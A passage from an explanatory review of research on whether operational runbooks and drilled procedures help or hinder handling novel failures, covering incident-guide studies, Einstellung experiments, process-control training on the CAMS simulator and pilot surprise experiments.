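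Other studies at Microsoft found smaller differences. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used records of which guides engineers had opened. For incidents in the two most severe grades, which page an engineer at once, mitigation took about 13 hours on average with a guide and 19 without. For the most severe grade, the paper reports 36 hours with a guide and 2 without, but describes this as a benefit of guides. The two numbers are probably swapped, because the average without a guide was 18 hours for the second grade and 19 for both grades together, so the average for the most severe grade without a guide must have been more than 19.

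*Nissist* (2024) reports that the average time was 60% shorter for incidents with guides. *FixItFlow* (July 2026) has the most recent figure, 2.3 times faster mitigation, but does not publish the underlying times.

| Source | Comparison | Time without a guide, as a multiple of time with one |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Practised engineers with playbooks against "winging it" | About 3, with no data |
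| Jiang and colleagues | 11 services | 6 |
| Shetty and colleagues | Serious incidents, by whether engineers opened a guide | 1.5 |
| *Nissist* | Incidents with and without guides | 2.5 |
| *FixItFlow* | Serious incidents with and without guides | 2.3 |

None of these studies is an experiment. Teams tend to write guides for faults that keep coming back, and an engineer who has seen a fault before will fix it faster with or without a guide. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also found faster mitigation with guides, but its account suggests that some of the speed attributed to guides may come from automatic monitors. These monitors often attach a link to the right guide, but they also collect diagnostic information and send the incident to the right team at the first attempt about 91% of the time. Incidents that end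 by themselves bias the comparison in the other direction, because they make incidents handled without a guide look quicker to fix. Guides very likely help with familiar faults, but nobody knows by how much.

Adding more runbooks doesn't guarantee faster repairs. At Amazon Web Services, a team of eight on-call engineers worked for 17 weeks with an AI assistant that looked up runbooks during incidents and suggested edits afterwards. In *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026) found that the team's collection grew from 57 to 78 documents and that its total length increased by 36%. The share of imperative wording fell by 23%, while vague wording became somewhat more common. The researchers don't treat these changes as a loss of quality, but an engineer in a hurry might see them that way.

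The weekly figures in the team's earlier paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, don't show a fall in resolution times over the whole period, although the paper describes one. Automatic alarms took an average of 4.2 days to resolve in the first eight weeks and 4.7 days in the next nine. The team had no control group, and both averages depend heavily on one or two bad weeks.

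### Luchins's water jars

The claim that procedures make people worse at improvising rests on experiments much older than runbooks. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people arithmetic puzzles about measuring water. One puzzle asks for 100 units, using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. You fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100 (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same method solves the next four puzzles, which use different numbers.

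The next puzzle had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 = 20 is much quicker. Most people who had practised the recipe kept using it, while people who came to the puzzle fresh nearly always used the shorter method. A later puzzle had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The recipe fails here, giving 42, but 28 − 3 = 25 solves it in one step. Many of the practised group could not solve it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German for a mental set.

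In the first puzzle, habit adds a few pours but still leads to the solution, just as an operator can clear a fault by a longer route than necessary. The second puzzle resembles a novel failure, because the known method gives the wrong result and people overlook an easy alternative. Luchins found that the effect was stronger when he presented the puzzles as a speed test, and most incidents also put operators under some time pressure.

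### Fixation in experts

Luchins's participants had known their recipe for only a few minutes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested whether experts get stuck in the same way. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), they showed chess players a position with a well-known way to force checkmate in five moves and a less familiar way to do it in three, and asked for the shortest win. Many strong players found only the well-known one. When the researchers altered the position so that the well-known method no longer worked, players of the same strength found the three-move win. The familiar solution had lowered performance to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in better players, and the very best mostly avoided it.

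*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, a second study that year, tracked players' eyes. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were searching for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares relevant to the first. Similarly, an engineer may sincerely say she has considered other causes when she has looked mainly at evidence for the first cause she thought of.

Knowing a subject well can cause fixation, just as knowing a method can. Jennifer Wiley's *Expertise as Mental Set* (1998) used puzzles in which people look for one word that goes with three others. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", a baseball fan thinks of "home" plate, but the answer is "glass". People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on misleading puzzles like this one than people who knew little. Replacing procedures with understanding may therefore not cure fixation, since a well-informed operator can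 get stuck on the first idea their knowledge brings to mind.

### Does holding a runbook have the same effect?

Experience held back the chess players and the baseball fans, who had no written procedure. An engineer without runbooks would still remember the fix that worked last month. The experiments are evidence about repeated success with one method. A runbook could strengthen the habit of reusing that method by sending every high-level alarm to the same first action, or weaken it by listing three possible causes and a check that tells them apart.

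Repetition is also less common in operations than in Luchins's laboratory. In Jiang and colleagues' data, only about 36% of the guides came up more than once in two years. Shetty and colleagues found more repetition over four months, but only 8% of guides were linked to ten or more incidents, and only six to more than a hundred. If the danger comes from drilling one answer, a team could look for it first in the few runbooks its engineers use every week.

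Unlike remembered steps, written ones carry the risk that an operator will be given the wrong guide. In *TSG Suggester*, Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of searching Microsoft's guides on 314 past incidents. The best method's top result was the guide the engineer had used in 55% of cases, and that guide was among the top five results in 82%. They argue that a plausible but wrong suggestion wastes minutes, and they recommend offering several candidates instead of one. They did not measure the delay, or whether engineers who start on the wrong guide find it harder to abandon.

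Including the expected result in a runbook may not be enough to break the habit. Luchins's participants could see that the recipe had given them 42 when they needed 25, and many remained stuck. A firm rule for when to stop following the runbook might do more, especially if it brings in somebody else. A colleague who has not spent half an hour on the first explanation is like Luchins's fresh group, as long as the engineer who calls her describes the symptoms and not just the theory.

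### Dekker's double bind

Procedures can also discourage improvisation without affecting how anyone thinks. In *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a double bind. When things end badly, operators are blamed for being rigid if they stuck to a procedure that didn't suit the circumstances, and for breaking the rules if they adapted the procedure without full knowledge of the situation.

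Suppose the runbook requires the storage tank's operator to close the inlet, but a temperature reading suggests that this would overheat a pump. She has to choose before she knows what will go wrong. Investigators will ask why she ignored the temperature if she closes the inlet and the pump burns out, or why she ignored the runbook if she leaves it open and the tank overflows.

Dekker's example is Swissair 111, whose two pilots reportedly differed over whether to get the aircraft down quickly or work through the smoke checklist first. Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated that from the first smell of smoke onwards, the crew did not have enough time to reach Halifax and land safely. The case therefore illustrates the dilemma but is poor evidence that following the checklist made the outcome worse.

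Dekker argues from cases and does not measure how often operators are caught in this way, but he identifies a separate way that procedures might do harm. If a company punishes failed improvisation more heavily than obedience that causes harm, a sensible operator will follow the runbook even when she doubts it. Managers would have to change what they punish, because better training wouldn't remove that incentive. Dekker also wants them to study why operators depart from procedures before pressing for compliance.

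### Hale and Borys's two models of rules

Hale and Borys's *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), a review of research on workplace safety rules, groups that research under two models. In the first, experts work out the safest method in advance, and rules limit front-line workers' choices. Departing from a rule is a violation, and management's job is to stop it. In the second, rules develop from the work. Operators are the experts, no rule fits every case, and much of an operator's competence is the ability to adapt rules to circumstances.

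Both models describe some workplaces well. The first is safer for a newcomer on a first night shift, who has little experience to guide her in adapting a rule. The second fits experienced people whose work varies a great deal, but it can also excuse shortcuts, because someone who skips a step to save time can call it adaptation. Hale and Borys draw on both models, proposing that organisations write rules, watch how people use them, and revise them in light of the exceptions.

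They also use Hale and Swuste's distinction between rules that set a goal, rules that define how to reach a decision, and rules that prescribe an action. For the tank, "do not let it overflow" is a goal, "if two instruments disagree, get a third reading before you open the drain" governs a decision, and "close the inlet" is an action. The prescribed action fails if closing the inlet destroys a pump. The goal still applies in almost any fault, though it gives the operator less help. A runbook that contains all three kinds of rule still gives her some guidance when the prescribed action fails. People who argue about whether procedures make workers rigid usually consider only rules that prescribe actions.

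### Attention and teamwork

Defenders of procedures reply that they make improvisation easier. Stress makes it harder to concentrate and remember. An operator who doesn't have to recall the next step has more attention left to notice an unusual pressure reading, which may be one reason operators trained on procedures have performed more steadily under noise. The trials of crisis checklists support the claim about memory. They did not test whether teams used the spare attention to look for unexpected problems, and people can also follow a checklist without watching for anything else.

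Runbooks similarly help people coordinate. When everyone knows the procedure, a colleague can anticipate the next action and notice when it doesn't happen. A runbook also specifies whom to call, which can matter as much as any technical step in an outage. The team at Amazon Web Services found that engineers who received the same suggestions tended to reach similar solutions, and it welcomed this predictability. But if the runbook is wrong, several engineers may make the same mistake, with nobody proposing an alternative.

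### Insufficient or harmful?

Plenty of evidence shows that procedures are insufficient. A few of the Amazon Web Services incidents had causes nobody had seen before, and in those the assistant offered generic advice or an irrelevant runbook. One incident came from a rogue internal software library that no document mentioned. The assistant produced a page on "dependency issues" that didn't help much, and the on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing runbook.

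Generating guides automatically won't close this gap. *FixItFlow* allows only commands that exactly match ones engineers typed in past incidents. This stops the software from inventing dangerous instructions, but it also excludes any command nobody has tried. The 26 engineers who rated its guides gave them an average satisfaction score of 2.58 out of 5.

In a survey of on-call engineers reported in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022), 22.2% called their standard procedures for alerts helpful, and the rest said the help was limited. They found the procedures much less useful for problems that involve many alerts at once than for problems with a single alert, which is to be expected because each procedure covers one alert.

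To show that procedures do harm, researchers would have to give a novel failure to people of equal ability and find that those with experience of a procedure do worse than those without. Luchins made this kind of comparison with water-jar puzzles. The nearest equivalent in a working field is Neal and colleagues' study of fire management trainees, in which those given extra teaching did worse on wholly unfamiliar cases. Neither study involved people using a runbook on a live system.

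Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that runbooks leave people able only to follow runbooks. Microsoft's engineers have more than 50,000 guides, yet Chen and colleagues found that improvised fixes ended 54.7% of serious incidents in the company's ordinary cloud services and 22.4% in its generative AI services. However, engineers may have used a guide for the diagnosis before improvising the repair, and they might have improvised better without guides.

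Runbooks may be worth using even if they do some harm in novel failures. If a runbook saves six hours on a familiar incident, roughly the difference in Shetty and colleagues' data, and one incident in 20 is novel, it saves 19 × 6 = 114 hours over 20 incidents. Fixation would have to add more than 114 hours to the novel incident to outweigh that saving, which is unlikely for a website. This calculation doesn't apply where a failure can kill people, because no amount of time saved on familiar faults makes up for losing an aircraft to a novel one.

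## Do operators who know how a system works handle new faults better than those who know procedures?

Researchers have tested this in experiments since the early 1960s. They usually teach one group of trainees how a simulated plant works and another group what to do when it fails, then give both groups faults they have not seen before. Most early experiments found no advantage for the group taught how the plant works, but several later ones found some. In the most detailed experiments, each group did better at a different part of the job.

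### Early experiments in which rules matched or beat theory

Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed research on mental models, including studies of process control, which means running something like a chemical plant from its instruments. They list five process-control studies, starting with one by Crossman and Cooke in 1962, in which teaching people theory or principles did not improve their performance and sometimes made it worse. They also cite two studies in which scores on tests of basic principles did not predict how well people ran the plant.

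*Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) cites older work by Crossman and Cooke and a 1977 experiment by Shepherd and colleagues. By its account, these suggest that people who learn procedures do as well as people who learn system principles, and sometimes better, on both novel and familiar faults. This is some evidence against the view that learning theory gives operators an advantage when the fault is new.

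Shepherd's trainees had to identify plant failures from a control panel. Two years earlier, *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975) had presented a simulator for this kind of task. It warned that asking people to report their reasoning, or covering the instruments so that they can see only one at a time, distorts the picture of how they solve the problem. Someone at a real panel may take in a whole pattern at a glance. What trainees say about a fault may therefore not accurately reflect what they understand.

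Morris (1983), in *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, had people run PLANT, a simulated production process in which fluid flows through tanks connected by valves. They had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. All four groups received minimal instructions. Beyond that, one group learned nothing more, one learned principles (how the variables in the process affect each other), one learned procedures for running the plant, and one learned the principles, the procedures and how the two were related.

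A written test showed that the groups had learned different things. But the instructions made no difference to production, and no group was better at diagnosing unfamiliar failures. The two groups with procedures kept the process steadier, while the principles had no visible effect. The last group's result is the most difficult for advocates of theory, because these people had the steps, the explanation and the link between them, which is close to what Hatano and Inagaki thought an adaptive expert needs. *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) is the journal version of this four-group experiment, so the two works count as one piece of evidence.

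Studies of electronics repair gave similar results. Rouse and Morris report that Williams and Whitmore tested people straight after a training course and again three years later. Over those three years, their knowledge of theory got worse and their fault-finding got better. They had presumably repaired a lot of equipment in the meantime, which suggests that the repair work improved their fault-finding more than the lectures had.

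Rouse and Morris argued that understanding can be useful, but that its value depends on the form in which people learn it and on whether anyone shows them how to use it. In several experiments on puzzles and mathematics, people did not apply what they had learned earlier to a new problem until they were told it was relevant. An operator who has passed a course on heat transfer may likewise fail to think of it when an unfamiliar alarm sounds.

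Lessons may also fail to replace what people already believe. Rouse and Morris cite three studies in which physics students kept intuitive ideas, such as that a moving object must have a force pushing it, after college courses had taught them otherwise. Everyday life rarely contradicts these ideas, just as uneventful shifts in a control room rarely contradict an operator's mistaken ideas about the plant.

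### A control panel from *Star Trek*

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, got a much better result with a more modest kind of theory. They taught 40 people ten procedures for making one light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. Two procedures were for when the device was working normally, and eight were for malfunctions.

Half of the people learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the controls of a phaser, an energy weapon in the television series *Star Trek*. In the diagram, power flows from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the operator connects one of them to the phaser and fires. People had to learn what an accumulator connects to, but not how it works.

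The diagram group took about 19 minutes to learn the diagram, then learned the ten procedures nearly 13 minutes faster than the rote group, so their training took about six minutes longer overall. A week later, the diagram group carried out a correct procedure in just under 80% of trials, compared with 71% for the rote group, and worked faster.

The diagram group was also better at improving on the instructions, which is a small-scale form of adaptive expertise. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some procedures inefficient. For example, if the booster's light stays dark after the operator turns on the power, no energy can reach either accumulator, so the operator can report the fault at once without going through the firing steps. A week after training, the diagram group took such shortcuts 48% of the time when one was available, compared with 16% for the rote group.

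People who had learned the diagram still sometimes reasoned badly. In one malfunction, the light for the main accumulator was on but the phaser would not fire. According to the diagram, this means the phaser itself has failed, so switching to the other accumulator is pointless. Yet 80% of the diagram group tried the other accumulator, as did 90% of the rote group. Both groups seem to have developed a general rule of trying the other accumulator whenever the first did not work.

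People with the diagram were also more likely than the rote group to decide, without pressing the button to check, that the device could not fire. This mistake accounted for 28% of their errors, compared with 5% of the rote group's. An operator who trusts a mental model may skip a test that would have shown it was wrong.

All eight malfunctions were part of the training, so this experiment provides little evidence about novel failures. Kieras and Bovair's second experiment is more relevant because they taught people no procedures and asked them to work out how to operate the device while thinking aloud. People with the diagram reasoned from it and found the procedures in almost the shortest possible time. The others mostly used trial and error, and reached equally good procedures with much more effort. Trial and error is acceptable on a toy panel, but an operator in a plant may not get to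 press the wrong button several times.

Kieras and Bovair argued that knowing how a device works helps a person operate it only if they can infer the steps from that knowledge. Most people can place a long-distance phone call without knowing how the network routes it, and learning about routing would not help them dial. By this standard, a simple description of how the parts connect can be more useful than a detailed explanation of the physics.

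### Evidence that theory helps with new faults

In 1988, Patrick and Haines found the opposite of Shepherd and colleagues' result. As Sauer and colleagues summarise the experiment, one group learned general rules for diagnosis and another heard a "technical story" about how the components of the system worked. The groups did equally well on familiar faults, but the technical story group did better on novel ones, as Hatano and Inagaki's distinction would predict.

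Kontogiannis and Linou (2001), in *Making instructions "visible" on the interface*, compared four ways of learning to diagnose faults in a plant. One group learned diagnostic rules of thumb, and another learned the rules together with plant theory. The other two groups learned plant theory and used it to work out their own diagnostic rules, one practising on an ordinary display and the other on a display that pointed out tell-tale signs of faults.

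In Kontogiannis and Linou's study, both groups that had worked from theory beat the group that had learned only rules on a task similar to the training. When everyone moved to a different plant, the group with theory and the special display still beat the rules-only group, but it was not significantly better than the group that had learned both rules and theory. It beat the group with theory and an ordinary display on only some of the faults. Theory seems to have transferred best when people also had a reminder of what to look for.

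### A simulated spacecraft cabin

The most informative experiments use the Cabin Air Management System, or CAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within set limits. The operator watches them and, if one fails, takes over by hand, works out which component is at fault and orders a repair on a maintenance screen. A repair takes a minute, and the program does not show whether the diagnosis was correct.

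The operator must also acknowledge alarms, some of which are false, and record the oxygen tank level every three minutes. These less important jobs compete for the operator's attention, so researchers can see whether people handle a fault well only by neglecting everything else.

The experimenters can choose how unfamiliar a fault is. "Practised" faults come up in training, while "novel" faults are of the same general type but do not. For example, a blocked valve is a novel fault for someone who has practised only with leaking valves. In the hardest faults, a component fails along with the maintenance screen and the controls the operator would normally use to deal with the failure.

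### Cooling the cabin with nitrogen

In one of these hard faults, the cooler fails and the operator loses the temperature controls. The operator cannot switch the cooler on by hand, which would be the obvious response, or repair it. The cabin keeps getting warmer, and the simulation counts an error once the temperature passes 23°C.

The solution is to let in more nitrogen. Nitrogen normally maintains the cabin pressure, but it is stored as a cold liquid, so adding more also cools the cabin. To find this solution, an operator has to look beyond the broken cooler and ask what else affects the temperature, then check which of those things can still be controlled and what else they would change.

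That last check matters because extra nitrogen raises the pressure and dilutes the oxygen. The simulation allows a pressure of at most 1,040 millibars and an oxygen share of at least 19%. Suppose the cabin starts at 1,000 millibars with 20% oxygen, so 200 millibars of the pressure comes from oxygen. If the operator adds nitrogen until the pressure reaches 1,040 millibars, the oxygen share falls to 200/1,040 = 19.2%, just above the limit. If the cabin starts with 19.6% oxygen instead, the share falls to 19% when the pressure reaches 196/0.19 ≈ 1,032 millibars, so the cabin reaches the oxygen limit before the pressure limit.

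This calculation leaves out the crew's breathing and the change in temperature, but it shows why knowing the trick is not enough. If the operator adds oxygen to restore the balance, the pressure rises further, and in CAMS higher pressure also warms the cabin. The operator has to cool the cabin a little at a time while watching three readings, with two side tasks still to do.

### The Hull experiment

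Sauer and colleagues split 25 people at the University of Hull, most of them engineers and chemists, into two groups and trained them for about six hours. Both groups practised on the same faults and could consult the same fault-finding guide at any time, including during the test. Since the guide served as a runbook, the experiment is about what to teach people who have one.

The instructor told 13 trainees to follow the guide. If they asked how parts of the system affected each other, the instructor said that following the procedures was most efficient. The other 12 received system training. They met similar faults together, predicted what each fault would do and then explained what had happened. The instructor challenged them when they were wrong.

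Eight months later, 17 of them came back for another test, seven from the system group and ten from the procedure group. The analysis covers only these 17. The main measure was the share of time that the cabin's five variables were outside their limits.

| Type of fault | System group, first test | Procedure group, first test | System group, after eight months | Procedure group, after eight months |
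|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Novel | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Controls unavailable | 12.4% | 13.3% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The system group did better on the two harder types of fault, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that the training made no difference. The researchers estimated the power of their tests at between 0.12 and 0.52, so even the best test had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect. The procedure group misdiagnosed slightly fewer faults at the first attempt (14.2%, compared with 17.2% for the system group), but that difference was not significant either.

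The system group clearly understood CAMS better. The researchers scored each person's knowledge of the three hardest faults, giving credit for explaining what would work and for showing it in practice. At the first test, the system group averaged 2.6 points out of six and the procedure group 0.7. In the practical half, the system group earned 1.4 points out of three and the procedure group 0.2. Yet the system group let the cabin's variables drift out of range for almost as long as the procedure group did, even though its members often knew that nitrogen would cool the cabin and the procedure group mostly did not.

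Sauer and colleagues found a likely reason in the records of participants' actions. The system group switched more parts of the cabin to manual control than they could manage, and they sometimes intervened unnecessarily. The researchers suspected overconfidence but had not measured it. The extra activity also took attention away from other work. While dealing with the hardest faults, the system group missed 31% of the tank recordings, compared with 9% for the procedure group.

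After eight months without practice, the procedure group took 131 seconds to identify a fault, up from 92. The system group's time hardly changed, rising from 109 seconds to 113, so the procedure group was faster before the break but slower after it. The procedure group's accuracy didn't fall significantly, perhaps because they spent the extra time looking things up in the guide, but nobody recorded how often people opened it.

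Both groups also became much better at the hardest faults, with time out of range falling by about half, a bigger change than any difference between the two kinds of training. The researchers thought an interview after the first test might explain the improvement. In it, they had asked everyone to solve problems about these faults, without giving away the answers, and this may have made people realise that the faults were manageable. In the second test, the procedure group took control by hand three times as often as before. If this explanation is right, a short discussion of a hard case helped these operators more than the choice between two six-hour courses did, but everyone had the interview, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

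### A clearer result over three hours

Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, reported a clearer advantage for system training. Again, two groups had six hours of training on CAMS, one focused on knowledge of the system and the other on procedures. They then worked for three hours, with loud noise during the middle hour. The system group was better at keeping the cabin within its limits, especially with complex and less familiar faults. The procedure group was better at the lower-priority tasks and was less affected by noise.

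This is the best evidence in the CAMS research that understanding helps with novel failures, but it is probably not independent of the Hull experiment. The 2000 paper uses only the first hour of a three-hour session that had noise in the middle hour, and it says the noise results are in a separate paper. The 2007 paper has the same three authors, length of training and arrangement of noise. If both papers describe the same trainees, the later one does not confirm the earlier one. It may have had a better chance of detecting the effect because it covers three times as many hours and did not have to leave out people who missed the test eight months later.

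The advantage also had a drawback that would matter in some jobs. Recording a tank level is a minor task, but an operator who forgets it during a crisis may also forget to call for help or check a second alarm. Real emergencies are also often noisy. Hockey and colleagues concluded that people in safety-critical jobs should learn to use both procedures and knowledge of the system.

### Twenty-five minutes of general rules

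System training takes hours and needs a skilled instructor. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues (2008) tested a less demanding alternative in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*. They trained 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, aged 16 to 22, on CAMS for about four hours. Everyone learned the standard procedures and had the fault-finding guide.

For 25 of those minutes, 19 of the trainees learned six general rules. Three were about diagnosis, including a warning not to confuse one fault with another. Three were about keeping the cabin under control, including advice to act even when the situation is unfamiliar. The other 20 spent that time learning how the European space programme selects astronauts. In the test a week later, the rules were on a card beside each screen, on posters and on a slide projected onto the wall.

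| Measure | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 29.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses, novel faults | 44.4% | 58.3% |
| Control failures, novel faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Control failures, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Self-rated fatigue, out of 100 | 53.6 | 36.7 |

Spending 25 minutes on the rules made diagnosis more accurate. But the rules helped at least as much with practised faults (19 percentage points fewer wrong diagnoses) as with novel ones (14 points fewer), so they seem to have made people more careful in general rather than better prepared for the unexpected. The rules did not improve people's understanding of CAMS either. The group with the rules averaged 9.6 on a 21-point test of how the system works, and the other group averaged 10.4.

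Control got worse on the faults that the rules were meant for. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the two sets of rules conflicted, since the diagnosis rules encouraged reflection and the control rules encouraged action. The group with the rules also spent less time with the history display open. This display graphs the cabin's variables over the past few minutes. Someone double-checking a diagnosis may not notice that the temperature is rising.

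The comparison slightly favored the rules, because the control group learned nothing useful while the others studied them. Another 25 minutes of practice might have improved the control group's diagnoses too.

Earlier studies could easily have missed the drawbacks, because none of those Sauer and colleagues reviewed tested diagnosis and control together. In one German experiment they describe, apprentices who learned general rules made fewer diagnostic errors in automated production plants. In another, people ran a simulated bread factory better with such rules. *Training in process control* (Burkolter, 2010), a thesis based on four further studies, also found that training methods affect diagnosis and control differently, and recommended designing training for each. The best training for finding a novel fault may therefore differ from the best training for keeping the plant safe in the meantime.

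### What the trainees learned as theory

One reason the results conflict is that researchers gave the name "theory" to very different lessons.

| Experiment | What the theory group learned | Result on new faults, compared with rules or procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | How the variables in PLANT affect each other | No difference in diagnosis |
| Patrick and Haines | What the components of the system do | Better |
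| Kontogiannis and Linou | Plant theory, as a basis for working out diagnostic rules | Better on a similar task; on another plant, better with the special display |
| Hockey and colleagues | How CAMS works as a system | Better control, worse performance on side tasks |

The training programmes that Rouse and Morris criticised were further from the operator's job than any of these, because they taught general subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. A thermodynamics course explains why liquid nitrogen cools the air around it. Structural understanding of the cabin includes facts that the course doesn't teach, such as that this cabin stores its nitrogen as a liquid and that the nitrogen valve still works when the cooler's controls do not.

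The difference between general and specific theory doesn't explain all the results, because Morris taught specific relationships and they did not help. How trainees used the theory may also matter. People in the Hull experiment spent hours predicting and explaining faults, and Kontogiannis and Linou's trainees used theory to find diagnostic rules for themselves. Being told how variables are related may not prepare people to use those relationships under pressure. Morris's fourth group is still a problem for this explanation because it learned how the principles related to the procedures, though it may not have had much practice reasoning from one to the other.

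### Rules that contain structural understanding

Rules and theory are also less distinct than they seem. For example, fluid might flow through five vessels in a row, with normal flow out of the first two and too little out of the last three. A useful rule is to look for the fault where the readings change from normal to abnormal, which here is the third vessel or the pipe leading into it. An operator can follow this rule without knowing any chemistry, but has to know which way the fluid flows.

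*Training and transfer of a structural fault-finding strategy* (Munley and Patrick, 1997) reports on training that used descriptions and diagrams of the flow through five chemical plants. People learned to identify features such as the direction of flow and to work out how the symptoms of a given failure would spread. The training taught both a strategy and how to use structural understanding, so a researcher could reasonably put it on either side of a comparison between rules and theory.

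Rules of thumb vary a lot in how much knowledge of the system they contain. Sauer and colleagues mention one for operators, which was to check for flow problems in the "overhead system". Using it depends on someone having already worked out which symptoms come from that part of the plant. They also mention an experiment by Stanley and others in which people controlled a production process better with a single rule, which was always to choose a setting halfway between current production and the target. That rule contains no information about causes, and it would stop working if the process began to respond differently.

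When people given rules do as well as people taught theory, as in Shepherd and colleagues' experiment, the reason may therefore be that the rule writers had put enough structural understanding into the rules. Such a result supports runbooks written with that understanding more than it supports runbooks that only pair each alarm with a list of commands. In the Swiss experiment, by contrast, some of the six rules were so general that they would have applied to almost any machine, and they did not indicate that nitrogen could cool a cabin.

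### Hours of practice

Trainees who are still struggling with familiar faults may be unable to benefit from theory about unfamiliar ones. In the Hull experiment, people wrongly diagnosed 9% of practised faults and 23% of novel ones at the first attempt. In the Swiss experiment, the figures were 40% and 52%, so the Swiss trainees did worse on practised faults than the Hull group did on novel ones.

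The Hull trainees were older, most had or nearly had technical degrees, and they trained for two hours longer. The studies may also have scored diagnoses differently. Still, the gap suggests that most faults felt somewhat new to the Swiss trainees, which could explain why the general rules helped equally with both kinds of fault.

Even six hours of training is very little compared with what a pilot or a reactor operator receives. The extra load of reasoning from a model might shrink with practice, in which case these experiments overstate its long-term effect. Alternatively, procedure-trained people might gradually develop structural understanding from experience, as the people in Williams and Whitmore's study may have done, and the difference between the groups would disappear. A study that lasts a few days can't distinguish between these possibilities. Practice on a wider variety of faults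 might also provide some of the benefit that the experimenters expected from teaching theory.

### How new were the new faults?

The novel faults in CAMS were mild. A blocked valve is an unlisted fault of a known kind, and the fault-finding guide's general approach still applies to it. The failed cooler with missing controls is an unforeseen combination. Understanding how the system works should help most with the combination, because the direct method is unavailable and people have to find another way to the same goal. Hockey and colleagues' results fit this, since the system group's advantage was greatest on less familiar and complex faults. An experiment with only mildly novel faults could easily fail to show the benefit.

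None of the CAMS experiments included a failure that broke the designers' assumptions. The program worked the way the instructors had taught, so the system group learned a correct mental model. Operators of real plants can't be sure that their model is correct. Suppose a maintenance crew had accidentally swapped the cabin's oxygen and nitrogen lines. An operator who understood the original design would open the nitrogen valve to cool the cabin, but let in oxygen instead. Someone without a theory of the cabin might not have touched the valve. But the operator with the theory would expect the oxygen reading to fall, and might be the first to realise something was wrong when it rose.

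## What happens to drilled responses when an emergency looks unfamiliar?

The trainees who ran the simulated cabin had practised for only a few hours, whereas airline pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers and take regular tests. If drilling a response were enough to make it available whenever needed, we should see this in pilots.

### The same emergencies in a new setting

In 2013 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published an experiment with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. According to an HFES press release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly in a realistic 747 simulator when emergencies took the form used in training. When the same emergencies occurred in situations that differed from the usual training exercises, the pilots frequently struggled or made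 critical errors.

*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (2023) reports that pilots responded more slowly and less correctly to a stall, low-level wind shear and an engine failure on take-off when these came unexpectedly. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. Wind shear is an abrupt change in the wind that can make an aircraft lose speed and height, which is dangerous when it is flying low.

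The pilots knew all three responses and could carry them out on request, but they had trouble recognising when one was needed. This is the mildest of the grades of novelty described earlier, a known fault in an unfamiliar setting. So a drilled procedure can fail even for a fault that it covers, before anyone needs the adaptive expertise to invent a new response.

Casner's explanation was that people in an emergency drill know "exactly what's coming and when", and Geven added that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms. Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, suggest that a pilot may repeat an exercise so often that there is nothing left to recognise, while good results make everyone think the exercise included recognition. An on-call engineer could have the same problem. If she practises switching to the standby database only in sessions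 titled "database failure", she learns the commands but doesn't practise suspecting the database when customers complain about slow search results.

The experiment does not show that drilling harmed anyone, because Casner and his colleagues did not test pilots who had never drilled these responses. Such pilots would probably have done worse in both settings. The researchers also did not report checking whether the unexpected versions surprised the pilots. A Dutch group set out to test this.

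### One stall, expected and unexpected

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, went through the same stall twice. The pilots first heard a 20-minute briefing on aerodynamics and the recovery procedure. They then practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls, in a moving simulator. They repeated the last one until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average.

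For the expected stall, the researchers told each pilot that something would stall the aircraft after three minutes, as it crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they said the stall exercises were over and the next part of the session was about illusions of movement. They asked the pilot to climb at the landmark and pay attention to how it felt. Just before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. While the pilot looked down at it, a simulated tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds and the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilot's knowledge. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

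The researchers scored four actions taken from the procedure that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends.

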